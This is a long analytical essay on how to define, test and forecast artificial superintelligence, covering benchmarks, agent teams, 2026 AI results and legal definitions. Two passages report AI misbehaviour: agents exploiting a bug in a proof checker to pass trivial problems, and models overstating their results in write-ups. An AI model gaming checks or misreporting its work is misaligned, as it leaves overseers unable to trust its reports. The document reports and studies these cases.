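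The best agent also behaves differently under this theory. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as already fixed will defect, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both copies end up with 1. Meulemans's agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The universal prior gives this expectation more weight, because a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated agents of that length take 2,000.

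The repaired theory no longer gives a single maximum score. Its agents settle into equilibria, in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the group. The theory also still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Rival limits

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a limit that takes computing into account. It is set by the program that would do best on a particular machine in a particular class of environments. Suppose an emergency service must decide within one minute whether to send an ambulance. One program is right 99 per cent of the time but takes ten minutes, and another is right 90 per cent of the time and takes thirty seconds. The quicker program is better on the present computer, but the slower one would be better on a computer ten times as fast, because it would finish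 in time.

This is a more relevant ceiling than AIXI for judging a real ASI, because it is the most that a given data centre could achieve, but it is also very hard to find. Russell and Subramanian constructed optimal programs only for a restricted type of agent. They also define a weaker standard, which lets the program run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Nobody can say what the best possible program for a modern data centre would be, so this limit does not show how much room for improvement is left either.

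Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about itself and rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The proof must also show that it would not be better to keep searching for a different rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal. AIXItl, by contrast, has a fixed search procedure that it cannot speed up. The Gödel machine, however, is optimal only relative to what it can prove. It would not make a rewrite that worked in every test if it could not prove that the rewrite helps, and most improvements in AI have come from testing.

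Genewein and colleagues list physical constraints that apply to any program: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and limits on how fast matter can compute and how densely it can store information. Bremermann's limit, for example, allows about 1.4 × 10^50 bit operations per second per kilogram. If all the ordinary matter in the observable universe had computed at that rate since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 10^121, or 2^402, operations. Even then, AIXItl could not have run every program of 450 bits, about the length of a 56-letter sentence. These limits rule out AIXI and its brute-force versions, but they are so far above what present computers can do that they hardly restrict an ASI.

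Limits on measurement may matter sooner. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster. The report also points out that building things takes time and energy, and that some logically possible arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce. It accepts that such limits do not show whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

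The remaining limits come from logic and complexity theory. Some problems take impractically long to solve in the worst case, though often not in typical cases. Many of the limits in complexity theory rest on conjectures that may be false. The exponential time hypothesis, for example, implies that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each produced a candidate refutation of this hypothesis. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so no ASI will overturn that limit.

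## Judging whether a system meets the definition

Genewein and colleagues accept that their definition of ASI leads to "completely impractical benchmarks", because a direct test would take years and need enormous numbers of people. If an expert costs $100,000 a year, a control group of 30,000 would cost $30 billion for a single task. Even with that money, nobody could recruit a proper group today, because the experts may use only the technology of 2010, and working chemists and programmers cannot forget the advances in their fields since then.

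Examiners therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which is more useful for showing that a system is not an ASI than for showing that it is one. The standard for each task is at least as high as the best individual's performance, so a machine that one competent professional can beat at many tasks is not an ASI. Examiners can establish this without 30,000 experts. It is harder to judge a machine that beats every individual but may still fall short of an organisation.

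### The evaluation problem

An examiner can test a system below human level by comparing its answers with ones that people have already worked out. Above that level, there may be no known answers to compare against, and people may be unable to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and list it among the obstacles that could slow progress towards ASI, because developers cannot easily improve a system if they cannot measure its performance.

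Some tasks are harder to check than others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so people can accept a proof that they could never have found. Nobody can check a pension reform in that way, because its effects take decades to appear and the same country cannot try the alternative at the same time. A test that included only easily checked tasks would measure ability in mathematics and programming well but would hardly measure the ability to govern.

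Existing tests also become less useful as systems improve. Genewein and colleagues report that models are quickly approaching human-level results on difficult tests of science, software engineering and advanced mathematics. Small flaws in a test start to matter when scores approach the maximum. If three of the 100 answers in the answer key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97, while one that makes the same three mistakes as the examiners scores 100.

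Strong systems may also find ways to score well without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and others, in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. An examiner who only counted the theorems accepted as proved would have recorded a sudden leap in ability. More capable systems are likely to be better at finding such loopholes, so automatic scores become less trustworthy at the level where examiners most need them.

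### Tests based on universal AI

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that could lead to a practical test. Their score cannot be calculated, but Shane Legg and Joel Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. Their Algorithmic IQ (AIQ) test generates random programs for a simple reference machine and treats each program as an environment. The agent interacts with each environment for a fixed number of rounds, and its AIQ is its average reward. Short programs are generated more often, so simple environments count for more without anyone having to calculate their Kolmogorov complexity. The test also reverses the sign of the rewards in half of the environments, so an agent that ignores its rewards averages about zero.

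The agents ranged from very simple learners to the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, and those that Legg and Veness expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Legg and Veness considered the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem. They took some hope from getting sensible results with the first machine they tried, but it was also the only one, and a single success is weak evidence that other simple machines would rank the agents the same way.

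Sampling makes the test practical but limits what it can detect. A sample of 10,000 programs will probably miss any environment whose weight is much less than 1 in 10,000, or about 2^(−13). A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe, as many human tasks might, would almost never appear. Researchers can therefore use the test to compare simple learning programs, but not to find out whether a machine could run a drug trial.

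A test that ranks one kind of agent sensibly may also fail on another. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs to take ordinary IQ tests, and that the programs scored much as people do. In related trials of a universal test, a basic learning program did about as well as human volunteers, although the volunteers could do many things outside the test that the program could not.

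Nader Chmait and colleagues extended this kind of test to groups, which matters for ASI because both sides of the comparison may be collectives. In *Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2015), they put agents in a small grid world where moving objects left rewards and penalties behind, and varied how much each agent could see and how much it could tell the others. Communication helped most when the agents could see little. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016), they found that a group's score depended on several factors, including the task and how the group was organised. This work shows how to score a group as a single agent, but the agents were simple programs and the groups were small, so we can't infer from it how a company would score.

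*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of both AGI and ASI that uses no human answers. The test measures how well a system compresses data and predicts what comes next. Given the digits 01 repeated 500 times, a system could copy out all 1,000 digits or write a short program that repeats 01. The program would also predict the next digit. Examiners can make the sequences as complex as they like, so the test need not stop at human level.

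King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, were far from AGI or ASI. That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of superintelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots*, Hector Zenil, one of the test's designers, describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. For all computable data, that is close to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. A large pharmaceutical company would fail the test too. The designers' own method beat the language models on short binary sequences in one comparison, but this does not mean that it could do more of the company's work than the models could.

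### Contests between AIs

Chess players avoid the evaluation problem by letting engines play one another. Ratings then connect the newest engine with human players through a chain of opponents. Suppose each new engine scores 75 per cent against the one before it, or odds of 3 to 1. Under the usual rating formula the odds multiply, so after four steps they are 81 to 1, and the newest engine should score nearly 99 per cent against the original. If the original was as strong as the best human team, the chain measures how much stronger the newest engine is than that team, even if the two never play.

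Genewein and colleagues list contests of this kind among their candidate tests for ASI. The chain needs at least one link to a human organisation, but for most tasks no organisation has competed. Multiplying the odds also assumes that ability lies on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the calculation gives contradictory results. Most of what organisations do has no opponent and no agreed way to win, and Genewein and colleagues ask what a superhuman test of cooperation would look like.

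They also suggest that one AI could set problems for another. This works well when a problem is easy to make and check but hard to solve. A program can quickly multiply two large primes, ask for the factors, and check the answer, even though it could not have found the factors itself. Few human tasks are like this. If the setter has to solve a problem to mark it, it cannot test a system much more capable than itself.

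### New concepts and new work

A test that asks a system to make scientific discoveries would never run out of questions. Genewein and colleagues point out that results would come slowly and irregularly, since a research programme may go years without a clear success. A discovery may also depend as much on luck or expensive equipment as on intelligence.

Hassabis suggested a more definite test in 2025. An AI would receive only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s, and examiners would see whether it came up with general relativity. He said no system could yet do this. The test is attractive because the examiners already know the answer, and because finding it required a new way of thinking about space and time, which more work along existing lines might not have produced.

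Genewein and colleagues explain the difference using three kinds of creativity described by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The first combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in an analogy. The second explores what existing rules allow, as AlphaGo did in 2016 when its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol surprised expert commentators. The third transforms the rules, as the founders of quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues think that AI's achievements so far arguably belong mostly to combination and exploration, and that transformation may be the hallmark of ASI.

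Hassabis's test would be hard to run fairly. Current models were trained on many accounts of relativity, so someone would have to train a new model only on text written before Einstein finished the theory in 1915. Far less text survives from that period than developers now use, so a failure might reflect the shortage of text rather than a lack of creativity. The test also sets a different standard from the expert collective. Einstein worked largely alone, with help from friends such as the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so a machine that passed would have matched an exceptional individual at one task. Almost every organisation in history would have failed it, and a machine that failed might still outperform them all at other work.

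Today's systems may fail to meet the definition because of what Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, calls an "abstraction barrier". He hypothesises that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond the concepts people already have. He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because turning the physical world into symbols requires something that experiences it. An AI below the barrier could be superhuman in speed and memory while only recombining human ideas. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

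This example shows less about machines than it seems to, because a person who had read only those books would not have arrived at general relativity either. The authors acknowledge that people needed millennia of collective effort to develop the concepts they have now. A fairer trial would give the machine telescopes, laboratories and time to build on its own discoveries. Lerchner's argument seems weakest for pure mathematics, where new concepts do not need laboratory tests.

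If the barrier exists, whether a machine limited by it could meet the definition depends on how often a good group of experts invents a basic concept within ten years. The machine would lose to the experts on tasks where they do this, but could still win the rest. Nobody knows whether that would amount to winning at "virtually all" tasks. Genewein and colleagues allow that large collectives of AIs might reach ASI even if the barrier kept each member near human level.

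### Whether groups of agents outperform their members

That possibility depends on whether a group of AI agents can do what one agent cannot. The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that divides up the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some debate. Teams and single agents had roughly equal computing budgets, so that a team could not win just by doing more work.

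| Tasks | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81 per cent better | 57 per cent better |
| Web research | 9 per cent better | 35 per cent worse |
| Office work | 6 per cent better | 11 per cent worse |
| Command-line computing | 2 per cent better | 19 per cent worse |
| Fixing software | 2 per cent worse | 15 per cent worse |
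| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39 per cent worse | 70 per cent worse |

In the financial tasks, several agents could look into different sources at once, but the steps of the Minecraft tasks had to happen in sequence. To make a wall from a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

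Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues could predict the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out cases, but they predicted actual scores much less accurately. The results for software and command-line tasks rest on only 20 examples each, so a single example changes a score by five percentage points. More importantly for ASI, comparing teams and single agents on an equal budget shows only whether dividing up a fixed amount of computing helps. The definition requires a different comparison, because the owner of an ASI could run as many copies as money allowed.

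*Swarm Scaling* (September 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers what happens as the number of agents grows. In a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as one agent to do equally well. Each member therefore processed half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team, working in parallel, could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that making a team ten times as large achieves only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists have found a similar loss in human research, where people duplicate or obstruct one another's work.

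If the same rate held up to 30,000 agents, they would achieve as much as one agent with about 140 to 1,350 times as many tokens. This extrapolates far beyond a four-agent team, but it suggests that counting copies greatly overstates what a collective can do. The human collective loses effort in a similar way, so this loss does not by itself favour either side.

The order in which a task's steps must be done also limits how much extra agents can speed it up. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps, in which each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a task has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain of dependent steps contains 25. A single agent needs 100 hours, and no number of agents can finish in less than 25. Chai finds that such simulations can roughly predict the best arrangement under suitable conditions. However,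 an examiner rarely knows all the steps in a research project before it starts.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the coordinator with a market. At each step, the agents that predict they can help place bids, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward the task provides. Suppose a planner bids 2, and a second agent then bids 3 to carry out the plan and earns a reward of 10. The planner makes a profit of 1 and the second agent makes 7. Agents that go bankrupt leave the market, and variants of the rich ones join it. Agents can profit from useful early work before the task provides a reward, because other agents will pay to continue from it.

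Qi and colleagues handicapped the agents, for example by giving each only one tool. On financial questions, the market's score rose from 45 to 60 per cent after 30 training tasks, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45 per cent. On mathematics, the market's best run scored 57 per cent, against 51.9 per cent for an unrestricted agent, but the market's average across runs was 43.9 per cent. These results show that a market can make a capable group out of limited agents, but not that the group reliably beats a single agent without the limits.

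These experiments used small teams, and companies have since tried much larger ones. In 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem (Davenport, 2026, *It's the Agents, Stupid!*). Coordination is also improving. At the software company Cursor, old and new teams of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared them and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected people to design these teams much as they design companies, but now thinks that AI can learn to organise the work itself. If that is right, the losses in earlier experiments may shrink. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists redundant output and lack of diversity among the reasons earlier researchers gave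 for the limits of large teams, and better management cannot give the agents knowledge that none of the copies has.

### AI in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic Mathematician Just Solved Math's Most Famous Problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

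The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence so far that AI can exceed an organisation in the quality of its work. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, more than sixteen times the ten years in the definition. The comparison is imperfect, because 30,000 experts never worked on it full time. Claude also had help from Levent Alpöge, who guided the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded without his guidance. The theorem is important, but it belongs to only one branch of mathematics.

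OpenAI's results of October 2026 cover more of mathematics and involved less human help. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) explains that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems but did not guide most of the work. The model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of these research problems, and nobody knows how many a large group of mathematicians would have solved in ten years.

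The translation of the software tool Bun was routine work on a large scale. It took 11 days, with only one engineer supervising Claude, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). The earlier estimate of 40 years for one programmer comes to about 80,000 hours. But people had already designed Bun, and the existing program showed what the new one had to do, so the task was different from designing something of that size from a vague request.

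The table roughly converts these jobs into hours, for comparison with the expert collective's 600 million. The row for the manuscripts is based on the assumption that a mathematician would need six months for each.

| Work | Human hours replaced | Share of the expert collective's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bun translation | 80,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 722 mathematics manuscripts | 722,000 | About 1 in 830 |

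The table has no row for the Riemann hypothesis because nobody knows how many hours solving it would take. For the same reason, we cannot judge from hours alone whether a machine has surpassed an organisation. On one problem, a machine and a mathematician together got a result that human effort alone had not produced.

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how well AI agents do real paid freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both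 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold improvement in about a year is remarkable, but Fable 5.2 still did worse than one professional on nearly 59 per cent of the projects. A large group of experts could produce results at least as good as that professional's, so Fable 5.2 is not an ASI. AI systems also fail many laboratory tasks. Clark reports on SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks that involve running a mostly automated laboratory, such as interpreting measurements or pressing a material into pellets. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, 45.3 per cent, at a cost of about $41 per task.

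In *Can AI Automate AI R&D Yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented but the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method.

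This is a small version of Hassabis's test, and it too stops working once a model has read the answer. It covered only the work of a few researchers on one method, so it is weak evidence about other fields. But the result matters more than the test's size suggests, because a system that cannot invent training methods is less likely to fill the gaps in its own abilities without help.

No system with published results met the definition of ASI in late 2026. The best ones could outdo every human organisation at some mathematical problems but fell short of a single freelancer on most of the varied jobs in the Remote Labor Index. Continued progress on that index would bring them closer to the definition, but the mathematical results would not unless similar results followed in most other fields. Even a score of 100 per cent on the index would only show that a system could match individual professionals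 on short projects.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, which seems to offer a way to compare current systems with the expert collective. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to attempt tasks, stopped them after eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to language models.

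Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file on 6 October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR last logged an update in May, so the file did not cover models released in the autumn. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that they have more recently grown about tenfold a year and predicts that the pace will slow.

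Extending these trends from 12 hours to the expert collective gives very different dates, depending on the growth rate and on whether we count the work of all 30,000 experts or only a single expert.

| Target | Human hours | Years needed, doubling every seven months | Years needed, growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert working for ten years | 20,000 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 30,000 experts working for ten years | 600 million | 14.9 | 7.7 |

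If the trend continues from February 2026 until the time horizon reaches 20,000 or 600 million hours, an ASI would arrive some time between 2029 and 2041. Extrapolating the trend to either target is unsound. The horizon describes tasks that one person can finish, and a 600-million-hour task would take one person 300,000 years, so there has never been a human completion time to measure. One person could work 20,000 hours in a career, but that target leaves out everything that makes a large organisation more capable than its members.

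The measurements also become sparse well before they reach either target. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needs much longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that even the updated set has relatively few tasks that challenge the latest models, which helps to explain the wide margin of error for Opus 4.6. The tasks also concern software and research engineering, so a model could have a very long time horizon on them and still be unable to negotiate a contract.

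Success half the time is a much lower standard than reliably outperforming an organisation. Opus 4.6 succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour horizon for 50 per cent success. If its chance of failing had been the same in every hour of work, its 80 per cent horizon would have been nearly four hours. The definition also requires the machine to do tasks better than the experts and much sooner, not just complete them. Cost might also stop the trend towards longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether these tasks are becoming possible only because developers spend more on each one.

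The time horizon can also understate what AI can do. Five months after the release of Opus 4.6, Sumner reported that Claude had translated Bun, a job equal to more than 6,000 tasks of 12 hours each. Claude could do it because the existing program and its tests made it possible to divide the job into small pieces and check each one. How much of an organisation's work a machine can take over therefore depends partly on how much of it people can divide and check this way. The time horizon does not measure this.

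## How the definition changes forecasts and laws

Published forecasts of superintelligence and related milestones range from the late 2020s to the twenty-second century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because forecasters use similar names for different events. People who draft laws and campaign statements also use similar names for different events.

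### What the forecasters are predicting

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely dropped the term AGI and forecasts a series of milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. An ASI must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

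The project measures "twice as far" in standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best person in a field is one in a million, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI would have to be about 14.3 above it. Only one person in roughly 5 × 10^45 would be that able, so the definition extends the curve far beyond anyone who could exist. The threshold also depends on how many people enter a field. If the best person were only one in a thousand, an ASI would have to be only about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. The project deals with this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, had trained for the job.

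The definitions of TED-AI and ASI both include a thought experiment in which the system arrives in the present day, receives the resources of a large technology company and has three months to prepare. It must then be able to automate 95 per cent of the jobs that Americans do remotely, and an ASI must do them at the higher level. Both tests use individual professionals as the benchmark, but a system that could fill nearly every desk job at Boeing would also be close to matching the company's design office.

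The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gave median dates for TED-AI from two of the project's forecasters, December 2030 from Daniel Kokotajlo and January 2035 from Eli Lifland. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both dates about a year and a half earlier. After another small shift in August, a reader commenting on the project's update quoted Kokotajlo's median as November 2028. ASI would come later than TED-AI. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30 per cent chance of ASI within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

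Since August, the AI Futures Project has made these forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without government restraint. The group wants governments to slow AI progress, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. A forecast of 2028 is compatible with this proposal because the forecast describes what would happen without the proposed measures.

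Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks how many months will pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In mid-2026 the median answer was 28.1 months, with a range of 8.45 to 117. The period starts when one system passes a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game. It ends when an AI can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best individuals, or can learn to do so within seven days. The tasks include cooking and professional sport, so the AI would need to have robots or invent them.

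The platform's median for weak AGI was September 2027, so adding 28.1 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the platform's median for "general AI", a less demanding milestone that superintelligence includes and so cannot arrive before. The forecasts are probably inconsistent because different people answered each question (357 forecasters for one and about 1,900 for the other), and because the sum of two medians is not usually the median of the sum.

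*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a much later median date, 2050, from experts surveyed in April and May 2026. They were forecasting when more than half of the expert panel would agree that AGI existed, which is a different kind of event. An expert who cares only about reasoning would vote yes long before one who thinks AGI requires a capable robot.

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious than the AI Futures Project. They say AGI may come within reach in a decade or less, but progress under current methods might equally reach its natural limits by 2030. They recommend keeping several models of progress and revising them often, because small errors in a growth rate compound into large errors in the forecast date.

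| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland, April 2026 | The same | About mid-2033 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Matches the best humans at any task, including physical ones | About January 2030, by adding two medians |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

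None of these events is ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it. All of them could happen while large organisations still outperformed every machine.

### Separating the definition from beliefs about progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition of TED-AI and the same model, so the four-year gap between their forecasts comes from their different beliefs. Changes in their beliefs also explain most of the shift in their forecasts between January and April 2026, when AI coding improved faster than both had expected and neither changed the definition.

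Two Metaculus questions come close to the opposite case, in which only the definition differs. In October 2025, the page for *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) showed a median of 32.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI, and 22.4 months to a "superintelligent oracle", which answers questions but does not have to act on the answers. Without the requirement to act, the median was about ten months shorter, although the two groups of forecasters were again not identical.

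The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the events are nearly the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Many respondents had probably not thought the questions through, since neither the definitions nor any belief about technology explains the 69-year gap.

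Newspapers added to the confusion by comparing different statistics. *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely, but several articles compared that year with later medians and reported a large delay. The most likely year can fall well before the median because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

How much a stricter definition delays the date depends on how fast one expects AI to improve. The AI Futures Project illustrates its August forecast with a simple model of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

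| Speedup required | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 21 months | 30 months |
| 32 times | 25 months | 35 months |

Raising the bar from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only four or five months, while a slightly slower growth rate delays it by eight to ten. If ability doubles every five months, a bar ten times as high delays the date by about 17 months, but if it doubles every five years, the delay is nearly 17 years. Whether "superintelligence" means beating the best expert or beating a company therefore matters little to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, since both would happen at almost the same time, but they may be a generation apart if progress is slow. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open, because nobody knows whether new capabilities will grow in proportion to computing power or only with its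 logarithm.

### One system under five definitions

A hypothetical system narrowly beats the best living expert in 95 per cent of fields. The remaining fields depend on long physical experiments, which it cannot carry out. Its owner runs a million copies, which coordinate reasonably well.

| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | Probably yes | Few remote jobs involve physical experiments |
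| ASI, AI Futures Project | No | Its lead over the best experts is too small |
| Superintelligent AI, Metaculus | No | It cannot learn to do every human task |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Probably no | It loses the experimental fields and may lose others |
| Human obsolescence | No | People would still add something |

The system probably counts as a TED-AI because the test concerns jobs that people do remotely. The AI Futures Project also requires enough copies to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. A million copies running nonstop work as many hours as 4.2 million people with a 40-hour week. That would be enough if there were 20 million remote jobs and the copies fitted within the computing limit.

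The system fails the same project's test for ASI regardless of what happens in the laboratory. If the best expert in a field is 4.75 standard deviations above the median and the system is at 5, it is still far below the threshold of 14.3.

On Metaculus, a single clear failure disqualifies a system, because the definition covers any task that people can do. The system might design a robot to play football, but it would fail if asked to run a two-year feeding trial on mice. The other definitions allow some exceptions.

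The definition by Genewein and colleagues is the hardest to apply. A million copies of the system with expert skills might well outperform a large company at software or tax law, where people can divide up the work, but beating every individual does not prove that they would. In the experimental fields, the system loses because the expert collective has ten years and a laboratory. Whether losing 5 per cent of fields disqualifies the system depends on the meaning of "virtually all", and it would be generous to count 95 per cent as enough.

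The obsolescence test gives the clearest answer. A large group of people with laboratories would improve the system's results, so it fails.

The TED-AI verdict also depends on how much money the system is assumed to have. The AI Futures Project gives its system a technology company's resources, enough to hire a contract laboratory. If the laboratory's technicians count as tools, the system can run experiments after all. If they count as part of the system, human work is again being credited to the machine, as in the hospital with 500 doctors.

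### Campaigns and laws

A law needs a more precise definition than a forecast because people can be fined or imprisoned for breaking it, whereas forecasters can revise a loose definition later. Regulators also have to act before a dangerous system exists, which is difficult if the definition describes what the finished system can do.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development would be done "safely and controllably". The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning.

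"All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them together. The system with a million copies already beats each expert in most fields, so under the first reading it needs only a larger lead to fall under the ban. Under the second reading it may be decades away from the ban, because humanity as a whole can draw on every expert, every laboratory and every other machine. The meaning of "cognitive" matters too, since a regulator who treated long experiments as physical work would ignore the system's main weakness.

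This vagueness is tolerable in a petition meant to gather support for a principle, but a regulator could not enforce the wording as it stands. Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether the finished one will significantly outperform all humans, and by the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has already done what the statement would prohibit.

The US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with three characteristics. It can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", and it may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all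 three.

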